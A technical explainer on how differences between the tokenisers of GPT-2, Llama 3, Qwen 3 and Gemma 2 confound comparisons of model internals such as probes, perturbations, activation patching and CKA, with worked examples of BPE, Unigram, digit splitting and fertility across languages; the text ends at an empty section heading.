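# Tokeniser differences as a confound when comparing the internals of language models

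## What a tokeniser does and how it can mislead a comparison

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict how a text continues. A separate program, the tokeniser, first cuts the text into units called tokens, and the network then computes one series of internal states for each token. A token may be a word, part of a word, a single character or a byte (the unit in which computers store text). Each family of models has its own tokeniser, so the one for OpenAI's GPT-2 can cut a sentence differently from those for Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama 3 or Google's Gemma.

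Researchers often compare how language models process text by running the same procedure on each. They might add typos to a text and record how much the internal states change, or look for the layer at which each model first represents whether a noun is plural. But the same typos may alter more of one model's input than another's, and the researchers may be reading the internal state for half a word in one model and a whole word in another. Differences in the results may then be due more to the tokenisers than to what the researchers meant to study.

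### From a string to a prediction

*Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a teaching tool that runs GPT-2 in a web browser, with the example string "Data visualization empowers". GPT-2's tokeniser begins with pre-tokenisation, a set of fixed rules that cut text into chunks at spaces and punctuation and leave each space attached to the word after it. This gives "Data", " visualization" and " empowers". The tokeniser then breaks each chunk into pieces from a vocabulary that it learned earlier from a large body of text. The first two chunks are in the vocabulary whole, but the third is not, so the tokeniser splits it into " em" and "powers". This division of the string into four tokens is called its segmentation.

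Every token in the vocabulary has an ID number, which identifies its row in a table of vectors called the embedding table. In the smallest GPT-2, each row holds 768 numbers. The model adds information about each token's position in the sequence, then passes the vectors through a stack of twelve layers. Each layer has a component called attention, which brings in information from other positions, and a small feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) defines an activation as the vector at one layer and one token position. Four tokens and twelve layers therefore give 48 activations. If the tokeniser had kept " empowers" whole, there would be 36.

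In these models, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The activation at " em" is therefore the same whatever comes next, and the model can't combine the two halves of the word until it reaches "powers". Names and rare words often split into more than two tokens. Lincroft and colleagues note that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four tokens for "Colosseum".

After the last layer, the model turns the activation at each position into a probability for every entry in its vocabulary. At " visualization" it gives a probability to " em", among about fifty thousand alternatives, and at " em" it gives one to "powers". Training adjusts the network's weights so that the token that came next in the text gets a higher probability. A model whose vocabulary contained " empowers" would have been trained to predict the whole word in one step.

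### How a tokeniser learns its vocabulary

Most of the tokenisers in question use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which began as a method of data compression. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch adapted it in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015) so that translation systems with a limited vocabulary could handle words that were not in their training data. The algorithm starts with single characters as tokens, counts each pair of adjacent tokens in the training text, merges the most frequent pair into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size.

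Hugging Face's tutorial *Byte-Pair Encoding tokenization* uses a corpus of five words: "hug" (10 occurrences), "pug" (5), "pun" (12), "bun" (4) and "hugs" (5). The starting vocabulary is the seven letters b, g, h, n, p, s and u. The pair "u" and "g" occurs 20 times, in "hug", "pug" and "hugs". No other pair is as frequent, so byte-pair encoding merges it first.

| Merge | Pair and count | hug | pug | pun | bun | hugs |
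|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | none | h·u·g | p·u·g | p·u·n | b·u·n | h·u·g·s |
| 1 | u + g, 20 | h·ug | p·ug | p·u·n | b·u·n | h·ug·s |
| 2 | u + n, 16 | h·ug | p·ug | p·un | b·un | h·ug·s |
| 3 | h + ug, 15 | hug | p·ug | p·un | b·un | hug·s |
| 4 | p + un, 12 | hug | p·ug | pun | b·un | hug·s |

If the procedure stops after the fourth merge, "pun" is one token and "pug" is two, only because "pun" appears more often in the corpus. The procedure doesn't use grammar or meaning, though its splits sometimes match them, as when "hugs" becomes "hug" and "s".

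To segment new text, the tokeniser splits it into characters and applies the merges in the order it learned them. The five-word tokeniser splits "bug" into "b" and "ug". In a toy example from Sennrich and colleagues, a tokeniser trained on "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider" splits the unseen word "lower" into "low" and "er". A tokeniser built this way can't represent characters missing from its training text, so the five-word tokeniser has no token for the "m" in "mug". Byte-level BPE avoids this problem by starting from the 256 possible byte values, which can encode any character. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 entries, made up of those 256 bytes, 50,000 merges and one end-of-text marker.

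Two BPE tokenisers can split almost any string differently if they were trained on different text, have different vocabulary sizes or use different pre-tokenisation. Pre-tokenisation divides text into chunks, and merges do not normally cross chunk boundaries. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026) point out in *TokSuite* that "New York" can never be a single token if its two words are always put in separate chunks, however often it occurs. They also note that a tokeniser trained on web pages full of the typo "teh" is more likely to have a token for it than one trained on edited prose.

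*Subword Regularization* (Kudo, 2018) introduced the main alternative to BPE, the Unigram algorithm. It starts with far more candidate pieces than it needs and removes most of them, whereas BPE starts with a small vocabulary and adds to it. Unigram gives each piece a probability and treats the probability of a segmentation as the product of the probabilities of its pieces. It then estimates how much less probable the training text would become without each piece, discards the pieces whose loss would reduce that probability least (a fifth of them per round, in Kudo's example), re-estimates the probabilities and repeats the process. It always keeps single characters so that every word can still be spelled.

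Hugging Face's *Unigram tokenization* applies this to the same five words, starting from fifteen pieces whose counts add up to 210. The piece "ug" occurs 20 times and has probability 20/210; "p" and "pu" each have 17/210, and "g" has 20/210. So "pug" has probability (17/210) × (20/210), about 0.0077, whether it is split into "p" and "ug" or "pu" and "g". Splitting it into three letters gives 0.0013. If each word is scored only by its best segmentation (Kudo's procedure sums over all of them), removing "pu" doesn't lower any word's probability, because "pug" can still be split into "p" and "ug", and "pun" into "p" and "un". Removing "hug" lowers that word's probability from 0.071 to 0.0068. By the same arithmetic, "ug" could be removed and "pu" kept, and "pug" would then be split into "pu" and "g". BPE cannot produce that split because it merged "u" and "g" first.

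Unigram also shows that a vocabulary alone does not determine how text is split. Kudo lists five ways to split "Hello World" using one vocabulary, from three tokens to six, and notes that a translation model treats them as completely different inputs. The tokeniser normally picks the most probable split. SentencePiece, often described as if it were a third algorithm, is a software library that can build either kind of tokeniser. According to Hugging Face's *Tokenization algorithms*, it works on raw text and includes the space in the vocabulary as a visible character, which suits languages such as Chinese and Japanese that do not put spaces between words.

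### Probes, perturbations, patching and CKA

Four methods account for most comparisons of model internals, and each depends on tokens in its own way.

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read some property from a model's activations. The researcher runs the model over sentences with known labels, such as the part of speech of each word, saves the activations from one layer and trains the classifier to predict the labels from them. If it does well on new sentences, that layer contains the information in some extractable form. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, stresses that the model and the probe learn separately, so a probe can find a property that the model never uses, and a flexible probe may simply memorise which words carry which labels. One check is to train a second probe on randomly assigned labels and see how much worse it does. This check doesn't address the mismatch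 that tokenisers introduce, which is that each label belongs to a word while each activation belongs to a token. GPT-2 splits "empowers" into two tokens, so every layer has two activations for the word, and the first contains no information from the second half.

A perturbation is a deliberate change to the input, made to see how the model responds. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied six kinds to GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 models. They replaced characters at random or with neighbouring keys on the keyboard, replaced words at random or with synonyms, replaced tokens at random, and shuffled tokens within a window. The first four change the text, which is the same for every model. The last two change the tokens, so replacing 30% of them replaces different stretches of text in each model family. Changing the text can also change the number of tokens. In the toy vocabulary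 above, changing "hugs" to "hubs" alters one letter but turns two tokens ("hug", "s") into four ("h", "u", "b", "s"), because none of the learned merges still applies.

Activation patching tests what an activation causes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it by asking where a model stores its knowledge of landmarks. The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while overwriting one activation with the saved one. If the prediction moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carried something that distinguishes the two landmarks. Copying from a normal run into a corrupted one tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while the reverse tests whether it is necessary, and the two tests can pick out different components. In both tests, the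 researcher has to match positions between the two runs. This is easy if both names have the same number of tokens but requires judgement if they do not, which is why Chan and colleagues patched only under token replacement and shuffling, where the count stays fixed.

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, gives a score for the similarity of two sets of activations. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it for comparing networks. Let $X$ be a table with $n$ rows, one for each item, and $p_1$ columns, one for each number in the first model's activation vectors. Let $Y$ be the table for the second model, with the same $n$ items and $p_2$ columns. After subtracting from each column its mean, linear CKA is

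$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\mathsf T}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\mathsf T}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\mathsf T}Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. What it compares is the pattern of similarities among the items: if items 3 and 7 lie close together in the first model, do they also lie close together in the second? The two models may have vectors of different lengths, and rotating or uniformly rescaling either set of activations leaves the score unchanged.

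Each row of $X$ must represent the same item as the corresponding row of $Y$, but the formula does not test for this. If both models have a single column with the values −1, 0 and 1 for three items, the score is 1. If the rows of the second table shift by one place, so that it holds 0, 1 and −1, the numerator becomes 1, the denominator is 2 × 2, and the score falls to 0.25, although the two models still hold the same three values. Tokenisation causes this kind of shift whenever one model uses an extra token, which moves every later position along. Cutting both sequences to the same length makes the formula computable but does not correct the shift. Chan and colleagues make this point about their own CKA scores, for which they truncated every input to 128 tokens, and they left out CKA comparisons between models partly for this reason.

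### Measurement effects and training effects

A confound is something that varies together with the factor under study and could produce the observed result by itself. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) contains an example. The study measured how far typos divert attention inside four models, and found Qwen most affected, then Gemma, Mistral and Llama. The order was the same for two kinds of typo at three levels of severity, so it is unlikely to be a sampling accident. But the models differ in architecture, training data and tokeniser, and the study attributes the difference only to "an architecture or tokenizer-level effect". Testing more typos or more sentences would make the ranking more precise but would not separate these possible causes. Vocabulary size alone cannot explain the order, since Gemma, which has roughly eight times Mistral's vocabulary, is the more affected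 of the two.

Tokenisers can produce a difference of this sort in two ways. The first is a measurement effect, in which the results differ because the experiment intervened on or read different units in each model. If a single model processes Kudo's "Hello World" under two of the five segmentations, its activations will differ in number and content, even though its weights, and therefore what it has learned, are the same. The same artefact can occur in a comparison of two models, where it is much harder to recognise.

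The second route is a training effect, in which models learn different things because they learned from different units. Altıntaş and colleagues give the example of the word "dogs". A model that receives it as "dog" and "s" can reuse what it has learned about "dog", but must combine two tokens to work out the plural. A model with a single token for "dogs" has nothing to combine, but must learn separately that the token has to do with dogs. Such differences can affect behaviour, since the fourteen TokSuite models share everything but the tokeniser and still differ in performance. Changing the tokeniser can also change a model's size and the number of tokens it trains on. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where to Find Them*, analyse a collection of models that share a 24-layer design and trained on the same documents in the same order, but with 85 different tokenisers. The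 models had between 0.98 and 1.60 billion parameters, because a larger vocabulary needs a larger embedding table, and they trained on between 9.0 and 10.5 billion tokens.

The distinction matters because the usual remedies reduce the measurement effect but not the other one. A researcher can align the activations by pairing those that cover the same stretch of text, for instance by reading each model at the last token of every word. Or the researcher can match the stimuli by using only words that both tokenisers leave whole. Both remedies make the units being compared more alike. Alignment may not remove the measurement effect entirely, since one model may have had two positions in which to process a word and the other only one.

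A tokeniser affects the weights a model learns. Suppose model A's tokeniser splits "dogs" into "dog" and "s", while model B's keeps it whole. An experimenter could test both models only on the singular "dog", which is one token in each. But during training, every "dogs" in the corpus adjusted model A's vector for "dog", whereas in model B it adjusted a separate vector for "dogs". If the two models' activations at "dog" differ, the tokenisers may still be the reason, and no choice of test sentence can rule that out.

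Whether a difference in tokenisers is a fault in the experiment depends on what the experimenter wants to claim. The claim could be about two released models as they are, or about architecture, scale or training data, with the tokeniser set aside. The experimenter has to decide which before choosing any controls.

If someone needs to know which of two models copes better with misspelt customer messages, the tokeniser is part of what they are comparing. A model that copes badly because its tokeniser splits misspelt words into many fragments is still the worse choice for that job. The comparison should therefore include the training effect and the way typos change each model's segmentation, provided that both models get the same misspelt text. Restricting the stimuli to words that stay in one piece after a typo would be a mistake, because customers' messages are not restricted in that way.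 Measurement effects can still invalidate a claim about internals, though. For example, "Qwen represents part of speech two layers earlier than GPT-2" is a claim about released models, but it is unsupported if the probe read whole words in one model and first fragments in the other.

A claim that architecture, scale or data causes a difference between models is harder to support, because the tokeniser's effect on training is a rival explanation that alignment does not remove. Conversely, Altıntaş and colleagues point out that comparing the released Qwen 3 and Llama 3 models cannot isolate the effect of their tokenisers, because the models also differ in data, training time and architecture. Chan and colleagues report differences between the GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 families, but say that tokenisers, model sizes and training histories limit how these can be interpreted, and they do not test architectural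 explanations. Their four GPT-2 models are easier to compare with one another because they share a tokeniser, so segmentation cannot explain a difference between the smallest and the largest, although several other factors might.

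## How GPT-2, Qwen, Llama 3 and Gemma split the same text

Before comparing two models, a researcher should find out how their tokenisers differ. The table gives the main tokeniser settings for one generation of each family. Altıntaş and colleagues compiled every row except the last for TokSuite. The last row gives the usual default in Hugging Face's software.

| | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2 | Qwen 3 | Gemma 2 |
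|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | BPE | BPE | BPE | BPE (some sources say Unigram) |
| Vocabulary size | 50,257 | 128,256 | 151,646 | 256,128 |
| Pre-tokenisation | cuts at spaces and between letters, digits and punctuation | GPT-4's rules, a variant of GPT-2's | GPT-4's rules, except for digits | cuts at spaces and between letters, digits and punctuation |
| Repeated spaces | one token per space | learned from data | learned from data | ready-made tokens for several lengths |
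| Digits | a run of digits stays in one chunk | groups of up to three | one at a time | one at a time |
| Contractions ("we'll") | cut before the apostrophe | cut before the apostrophe | cut before the apostrophe | no special rule |
| Characters not in the vocabulary | bytes | bytes | bytes | bytes |
| Unicode normalisation | none | none | NFC | none |
| Start token added | no | yes | no | yes |

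A start token is a special marker placed before the text. It shifts every later position by one, and activations at the first position are often unusual, so a comparison should treat it the same way in both models. Whether the tokeniser adds one is a setting that researchers often override. In *TokLens*, a study of 24 tokenisers in 15 languages, Chiu (2026) removed all special markers when counting tokens but added a start token for every model when measuring prediction loss. The safest way to check for a start token is to tokenise a short string and print the IDs.

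Published vocabulary sizes can differ slightly for the same tokeniser, probably because studies count special markers and reserved entries differently. Chiu, for example, gives 256,000 for Gemma 2 and 151,669 for Qwen 3. Chiu counts 151,665 entries for Qwen2.5, and its tokens per word match Qwen 3's in all fifteen languages. The two generations therefore seem to share a tokeniser apart from a few markers.

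Other families have changed far more between generations. Llama 2 used SentencePiece and had 32,000 entries, while Llama 3 has four times as many and does not use SentencePiece. Qwen 3 is no longer the newest Qwen. Alibaba has released the weights of Qwen4-35B-A3B (TechNode, *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context*, 2026), so outside researchers can study its activations. They can't do this with the larger Qwen4-Max, whose weights remain closed (Stan, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, 2026). The settings above may not carry over to Qwen4, or to releases of Llama and Gemma later than those in the table.

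### "Byte-level BPE", "expanded BPE" and "SentencePiece"

More than one of the labels "byte-level BPE", "expanded BPE" and "SentencePiece" can apply to the same tokeniser. "Byte-level" describes the alphabet that the merges start from, "expanded" describes how the developer arrived at the vocabulary, and "SentencePiece" is the name of a software library. Comparisons sometimes treat the labels as alternatives, describing GPT-2 and Qwen as byte-level BPE, Llama 3 as expanded BPE and Gemma as SentencePiece. But Llama 3's tokeniser is both expanded and byte-level, and *Say Anything but This* (Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee, 2026) puts it in the same byte-level group as Qwen 3's.

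Specialist papers also mix up tokenisation algorithms and the libraries that implement them. Ayoobi and colleagues name SentencePiece as a fourth algorithm in a list that includes BPE and Unigram, and *AdaptBPE* (Liyanage and Yvon, 2026) also treats it as an alternative to BPE. GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 both use BPE, but Chiu's list of tokenisers gives GPT-2's type as "BPE" and Llama 3.1's as "tiktoken", which is OpenAI's tokeniser library.

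Meta built Llama 3's vocabulary by taking about 100,000 tokens from tiktoken and adding about 28,000 more, mainly for languages other than English. Chiu's measurements fit this account. The tokeniser of Microsoft's Phi-4, which has a tiktoken-style vocabulary of 100,352 entries, split 60,190 bytes of English into 14,143 tokens. Llama 3.1's split the same text into 14,113, so the 28,000 extra entries saved only 30 tokens. The gap is much larger in Hindi, where Phi-4 uses 5.2 tokens per word and Llama 3.1 uses 3.0, and in Arabic, where the figures are 4.4 and 2.7. "Expanded" therefore describes the vocabulary's language coverage and does not imply a different algorithm.

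The starting alphabet matters most outside English. UTF-8, the usual encoding for text, uses one byte for an English letter, two for the Danish "ø" and three for most Chinese characters. *From Bytes to Subwords* (van der Goot, 2026) prints the bytes of the Chinese word for "children", 孩子们, whose first two characters both begin with the bytes E5 AD. A byte-level tokeniser could merge those two bytes into a token that covers two-thirds of either character and corresponds to no readable text. Gemma's tokeniser starts from whole characters and uses bytes only for characters that its vocabulary lacks, so each of its tokens is either a single byte or a string of complete characters.

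All four tokenisers can represent any character, but they can use different numbers of tokens for the same text. The emoji for Japan's flag consists of two Unicode characters, one for J and one for P. Altıntaş and colleagues found that GPT-2, Qwen 3 and Gemma 2 turn it into two tokens, one per character, whereas Llama 3.2 falls back on bytes.

### Does Gemma use BPE or Unigram?

Sources disagree about which tokenisation algorithm Gemma uses. Ayoobi and colleagues write that Gemma 3 uses Unigram, but they cite only the paper that introduced SentencePiece, a library that supports both Unigram and BPE, so the citation doesn't establish which one Google chose. Chiu lists Gemma 2 as SentencePiece BPE. Altıntaş and colleagues label it Unigram, and their footnote explains the conflict. They read Google's report as describing a Unigram tokeniser, but the implementation distributed through Hugging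 Face specifies BPE.

The implementation should take precedence because it produces the tokens that the model receives in an experiment. Anyone who runs Gemma 2 through Hugging Face is using BPE. Van der Goot also provides indirect support. Among the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in November 2025, every model with a size such as "7B" in its name, which usually indicates a recent generative model, used BPE.

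For Gemma 3 and later releases, the file `tokenizer.json` specifies whether the tokeniser uses BPE or Unigram. A BPE file also contains an ordered list of merges, while a Unigram file has a score for each piece. The algorithm affects what a researcher can infer about splits, because an early merge can block a more sensible token later in BPE but not in Unigram.

### Apostrophes, brackets, spaces and accents

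Pre-tokenisation rules are usually written as a regular expression, a pattern that a program matches against text from left to right. Of the 500 models that van der Goot examined, 180 have a byte-level BPE tokeniser with such a pattern, and three patterns cover most of them. The most common, used in 91 tokenisers, corresponds to GPT-2's rules. The other two are newer and correspond to the rules of Qwen 3 (38 tokenisers) and Llama 3 (17). They differ from each other in how they treat digits.

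All three patterns begin with a list of English contraction endings, such as "'ll" and "'m". They split "we'll" into "we" and "'ll", as intended, but they also match these characters where there is no contraction. Van der Goot's example is "e'mail", which becomes "e", "'m" and "ail". GPT-2's older pattern recognises only lower-case endings, so it cuts "DON'T" into three chunks ("DON", "'", "T"), while Llama 3 and Qwen 3 cut it into two ("DON", "'T").

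The newer patterns also let one punctuation mark join the letters after it. If a text begins with "(hello", GPT-2 separates the bracket from the word, whereas Llama 3 and Qwen 3 put both in one chunk. A merge can then join the bracket to some or all of the word. Mid-sentence, where a space comes before the bracket, all three patterns attach that space to the bracket and leave "hello" as a chunk without its usual leading space. Putting a target word in brackets or quotation marks mid-sentence may therefore change the word's first token in all three models.

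The missing space matters because the vocabularies of all four families have separate entries for many words with and without a leading space. The two entries have unrelated IDs and separate embeddings. Ayoobi and colleagues give "February" as an example. Altıntaş and colleagues found that Gemma 2 also has separate tokens for capitalised and lower-case versions of "hello". So a word presented alone, or at the start of a prompt, may be a different token from the same word in mid-sentence.

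The four tokenisers also differ in how they handle accents. Unicode can represent "é" as one character or as "e" followed by a combining accent. The two forms look identical on screen but consist of different bytes. Qwen 3 applies NFC normalisation, which converts the second form to the first. The other three tokenisers leave both forms unchanged and may produce different tokens for them. If the stimuli contain accents, the researcher can apply NFC to every text before tokenising it, so that all four models start from the same characters. This would be wrong in a study of how models respond to the two encodings, since it would erase the difference between them.

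### Splitting "1989"

The four families have three digit rules between them, and a year is enough to show how they differ.

| | Chunks after pre-tokenisation | Number of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1989 | 1 to 4, depending on the merges |
| Llama 3 | 198 · 9 | 2 to 4, depending on the merges |
| Qwen 3 | 1 · 9 · 8 · 9 | 4 |
| Gemma 2 | 1 · 9 · 8 · 9 | 4 |

GPT-2's rule separates numbers from letters but does not split up the digits within a number, so BPE can make "1989" a single token if the year was frequent enough in its training text. Llama 3's rule groups digits in threes from the left, so "1989" becomes "198" and "9", and "198" may be split further. Altıntaş and colleagues illustrate this with "username12345", which the rule splits into "username", "123" and "45". If "123" is not in the vocabulary, it is split further into "1" and "23".

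In a sentence, the year normally follows a space. GPT-2's pattern attaches that space to the number. The Llama 3 and Qwen 3 patterns separate spaces from digits, so the space becomes its own token, and Qwen 3 uses five tokens for the space and the year together.

Suppose a researcher wants to know which layer of each model first represents a year's decade. If Llama 3 keeps "198" as one token, every year from 1980 to 1989 begins with the same token, and a probe could read the decade from that token's embedding, before the first layer. Qwen 3 and Gemma 2 have to combine three separate digits to get the same information. Llama 3 would therefore seem to identify decades earlier only because of how its tokeniser groups digits. Probing every model at the token containing the last digit would not make the comparison fair either, because that token is "9" for 1989, 1979 and 2009 in Llama 3, Qwen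 3 and Gemma 2, but could be the whole year in GPT-2.

### Ordinary words, misspellings and Turkish

Most common English words are a single token in all four vocabularies, so differences appear mainly in longer or rarer words. In an example from Ayoobi and colleagues, "unbelievable" is a single token with ID 66917. When they asked a model to replace the word, it produced three tokens, "un", "bel" and "ievable". They don't name the model, but the last token's ID is 179086, which is too high for any of the Llama, Qwen or Mistral vocabularies they tested, so the example must come from Gemma 3.

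Misspellings often remove the familiar token. Altıntaş and colleagues tested the old spelling "capitall", which most of their fourteen tokenisers split into "capit" and "all". They describe this division as morpheme-like (a morpheme is the smallest part of a word that carries meaning), but it loses the token "capital", and "all" is an unrelated English word. Two tokenisers outside the four families, those of mBERT and XGLM, kept "capital" and split off only the extra "l".

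The same study shows how all four families split the Turkish word "saatteki", which means roughly "in the hour". The word consists of "saat" (hour), "te" (in) and "ki", which turns the phrase into a modifier. A common misspelling is "saatdeki".

| | saatteki (correct) | saatdeki (misspelt) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | sa · at · te · ki | sa · at · d · eki |
| Llama 3.2 | sa · atte · ki | sa · at · deki |
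| Qwen 3 | sa · atte · ki | sa · at · de · ki |
| Gemma 2 | sa · atte · ki | saat · de · ki |

None of the four keeps "saat" whole in the correct spelling. Llama 3.2, Qwen 3 and Gemma 2 all split it in the middle. GPT-2, which has the smallest vocabulary, comes closest to the grammatical split because it separates "te" and "ki". Gemma 2 separates all three morphemes only when the word is misspelt, probably because of the order of its merges. In the correct spelling, BPE forms "atte" first, which uses up letters needed for "saat". The "d" in the misspelling prevents that merge, so "saat" can form.

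The boundaries move in every model, but the number of tokens changes only in Qwen 3, from three to four. A researcher who checked only the token count would miss most of the disruption. Misspelling can also reduce the count. GPT-2 and Gemma 2 split "ineğin" ("the cow's") into "ine", "ğ" and "in", but split the incorrect "inekin" into just "ine" and "kin".

### Tokens per word in different languages

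Fertility, the average number of tokens per word, roughly indicates how often such splits occur. Altıntaş and colleagues measured it on translations of the same sentences into five languages, using a separate word-splitting program for each language. Chiu used Wikipedia articles written in each language and counted anything between two spaces as a word.

| Language | Measured by | GPT-2 | Llama 3 | Qwen 3 | Gemma 2 |
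|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Altıntaş and colleagues | 1.30 | 1.26 | 1.28 | 1.14 |
| Italian | Altıntaş and colleagues | 1.99 | 1.81 | 1.83 | 1.54 |
| Turkish | Altıntaş and colleagues | 3.20 | 2.38 | 2.58 | 2.23 |
| Farsi | Altıntaş and colleagues | 4.91 | 1.94 | 2.45 | 1.83 |
| Chinese | Altıntaş and colleagues | 3.54 | 1.49 | 1.21 | 1.28 |
| English | Chiu | 1.63 | 1.55 | 1.57 | 1.42 |
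| Turkish | Chiu | 3.7 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| Russian | Chiu | 7.2 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| Arabic | Chiu | 5.9 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| Hindi | Chiu | 8.3 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Korean | Chiu | 8.7 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.1 |

The four tokenisers are fairly close on average in English, but they differ in how often they split words, which matters for word-level probes. Altıntaş and colleagues found that GPT-2 splits 23% of English words and Gemma 2 only 11%. The gaps are much larger in other languages. A ten-word Hindi sentence would take about 83 tokens in GPT-2, 45 in Qwen 3, 30 in Llama 3 and 25 in Gemma 2.

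The two studies' figures should not be mixed, because Chiu counts anything between two spaces as a word. A word with a comma attached therefore counts as one word but usually needs at least two tokens, which raises Chiu's numbers. The definition does not work for Japanese, Chinese and Thai, where a whole clause may contain no spaces. This is why Chiu's figure for GPT-2 in Japanese is 91 tokens per "word", and Chiu warns that such values are hard to interpret.

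Chiu's English figures also imply different word lengths for the same text. Multiplying tokens per word by characters per token should give the average word length, which doesn't depend on the tokeniser. But the product is about 6.5 characters for Llama 2 (1.52 × 4.27) and about 8.0 for Llama 3.1 (1.55 × 5.14). This is probably because Chiu's fertility formula tokenises each word separately, without the space that would precede it in a sentence. A tokeniser that stores most words with a space attached then needs extra tokens, unless its software adds the space automatically, as Llama 2's does. For experiments on running text, it is better to tokenise whole sentences and count the tokens within each word.

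### Why a larger vocabulary may not help

If everything else stays the same, a larger vocabulary produces fewer tokens. When Schaeffer and Koyejo trained BPE tokenisers of many sizes on one corpus with one set of rules, tokens per byte fell as the vocabulary grew. The tokenisers of released models also differ in other ways, and a larger vocabulary often doesn't produce fewer tokens. Gemma 2's vocabulary is twice the size of Llama 3.1's, but on Chiu's 60,190-byte English sample Gemma 2 used 14,428 tokens and Llama 3.1 used 14,113. Qwen2.5, whose vocabulary is also larger than Llama 3.1's, used 14,862.

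Part of the reason may be the digit rules, since Qwen and Gemma use a separate token for every digit, whatever their vocabulary size. Pre-tokenisation can matter more than vocabulary size. Schaeffer and Koyejo compared two released tokenisers with 200,000 entries each, one of which could merge across word boundaries. On the same English text, untrained models that gave every token equal probability differed by 0.88 bits per byte. Their loss is 17.6 bits per token, so the tokeniser that could merge across word boundaries must have used about one fewer token for every 20 bytes of text.

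How a developer divides the vocabulary among languages also matters. Qwen 3 has about 23,000 more entries than Llama 3 but needs about 50% more tokens per Hindi word. In Chinese, Qwen 3 uses fewer tokens than Gemma 2, although Gemma 2's vocabulary is about 100,000 entries larger. Chiu concludes that a large vocabulary is "necessary but not sufficient" for good coverage of non-Latin scripts.

Many vocabulary entries are also of little use for a given text. Some differ from another entry only in a capital letter or a leading space. Liyanage and Yvon describe others that BPE creates as steps towards longer tokens and that rarely appear in the final segmentation. They also note that many tokens in a multilingual vocabulary become useless when the model handles only a few languages.

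A low token count can be misleading. Altıntaş and colleagues measured only 1.99 tokens per Turkish word for Google's mBERT, fewer than for any of the four families, even though its vocabulary of 110,000 entries is smaller than those of Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 2. But mBERT can't fall back on bytes when its vocabulary doesn't cover a word. It replaces "ineğin" with a single unknown-word marker, which counts as one token and discards the spelling.

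Fertility also doesn't show where the token boundaries fall. In *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted*, Alqahtani, Nayeem and colleagues (2026) argue that vocabulary size and fertility are poor guides to how well tokens match linguistic units, and that tokenisers with similar fertility can divide words quite differently. Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2 both split the misspelt "saatdeki" into three tokens, but the second token is "at" in one model and "de" in the other, so a researcher who read the activation at that position would be comparing different parts of the word.

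## What a text perturbation changes under each tokeniser

A perturbation rate of 30% can mean 30% of characters, of words or of tokens. Tokenisers divide text differently, so two models given the same rate in one unit usually receive different rates in the others. The table shows what each common perturbation keeps the same across models if the researcher edits characters and words once and gives every model the same edited text.

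| Perturbation | Same for every model | Different between models | Token count after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing characters | edited characters, affected words | changed tokens | usually changes |
| Replacing whole words | affected words, new words | number of tokens removed and added | often changes |
| Deleting words | deleted words | number of tokens lost | falls |
| Replacing tokens | share of tokens replaced | overwritten text, number of affected words, replacements | stays the same |
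| Shuffling tokens within a window | share of tokens in the window | length of text in the window | stays the same |

When an edit changes the token count, every later token shifts position. In one maths problem from *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, typos raised Llama 3.1's token count from 48 to 63, so the last token moved by 15 positions. Cutting the corrupted problem back to 48 tokens would have restored the count but removed the end of the question.

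### Exposure of words and tokens

Exposure here means the probability that at least one edit reaches a given unit. Suppose a researcher replaces each token independently with probability $p$. A word of $k$ tokens escapes only if all $k$ tokens escape, which has probability $(1-p)^k$. Its exposure is therefore

$$E = 1-(1-p)^k$$

At $p = 0.3$ this is 0.30 for a word of one token, 0.51 for two tokens and 0.76 for four.

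The replacements still overwrite the same share of the text on average under each tokeniser, because each character belongs to one token and every token is replaced with the same probability $p$. But with long tokens the text loses some whole words and keeps the rest intact, while with short tokens it loses pieces of many words.

In English the effect is modest. Altıntaş and colleagues found that GPT-2 splits 23% of English words and Gemma 2 splits 11%, and their fertility figures imply about 2.3 tokens per split word in both. Replacing 30% of tokens would therefore affect about 36% of words in GPT-2 and 33% in Gemma 2. In Hindi, Chiu's averages of 8.3 and 2.5 tokens per word give 95% and 59%. These Hindi figures are somewhat too high, because exposure rises more slowly as $k$ grows. If half the words in a text have one token and half have three, their average exposure at $p = 0.3$ is 0.48,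 but applying the formula to the average of two tokens gives 0.51. Calculating each word's exposure before averaging avoids this error.

Character edits reverse the pattern. If the researcher replaces each character with probability $q$, a word of $L$ characters has exposure $1-(1-q)^L$ under every tokeniser, but a token's exposure depends on its length. At $q = 0.05$, a twelve-letter word has exposure 0.46, and so does its single token if the tokeniser keeps the word whole, but if the tokeniser splits it into three four-letter tokens, each has exposure 0.19. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) reports an average of 4.35 bytes per English token for Qwen3.8-27B. A token of that length has an exposure of 0.20 at a 5% character rate and 0.79 at 30%.

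Different kinds of perturbation also change different shares of words at the same rate. Replacing 5% of characters changes 23% of five-letter words, while replacing 5% of words changes only 5%.

### How one typo changes several tokens

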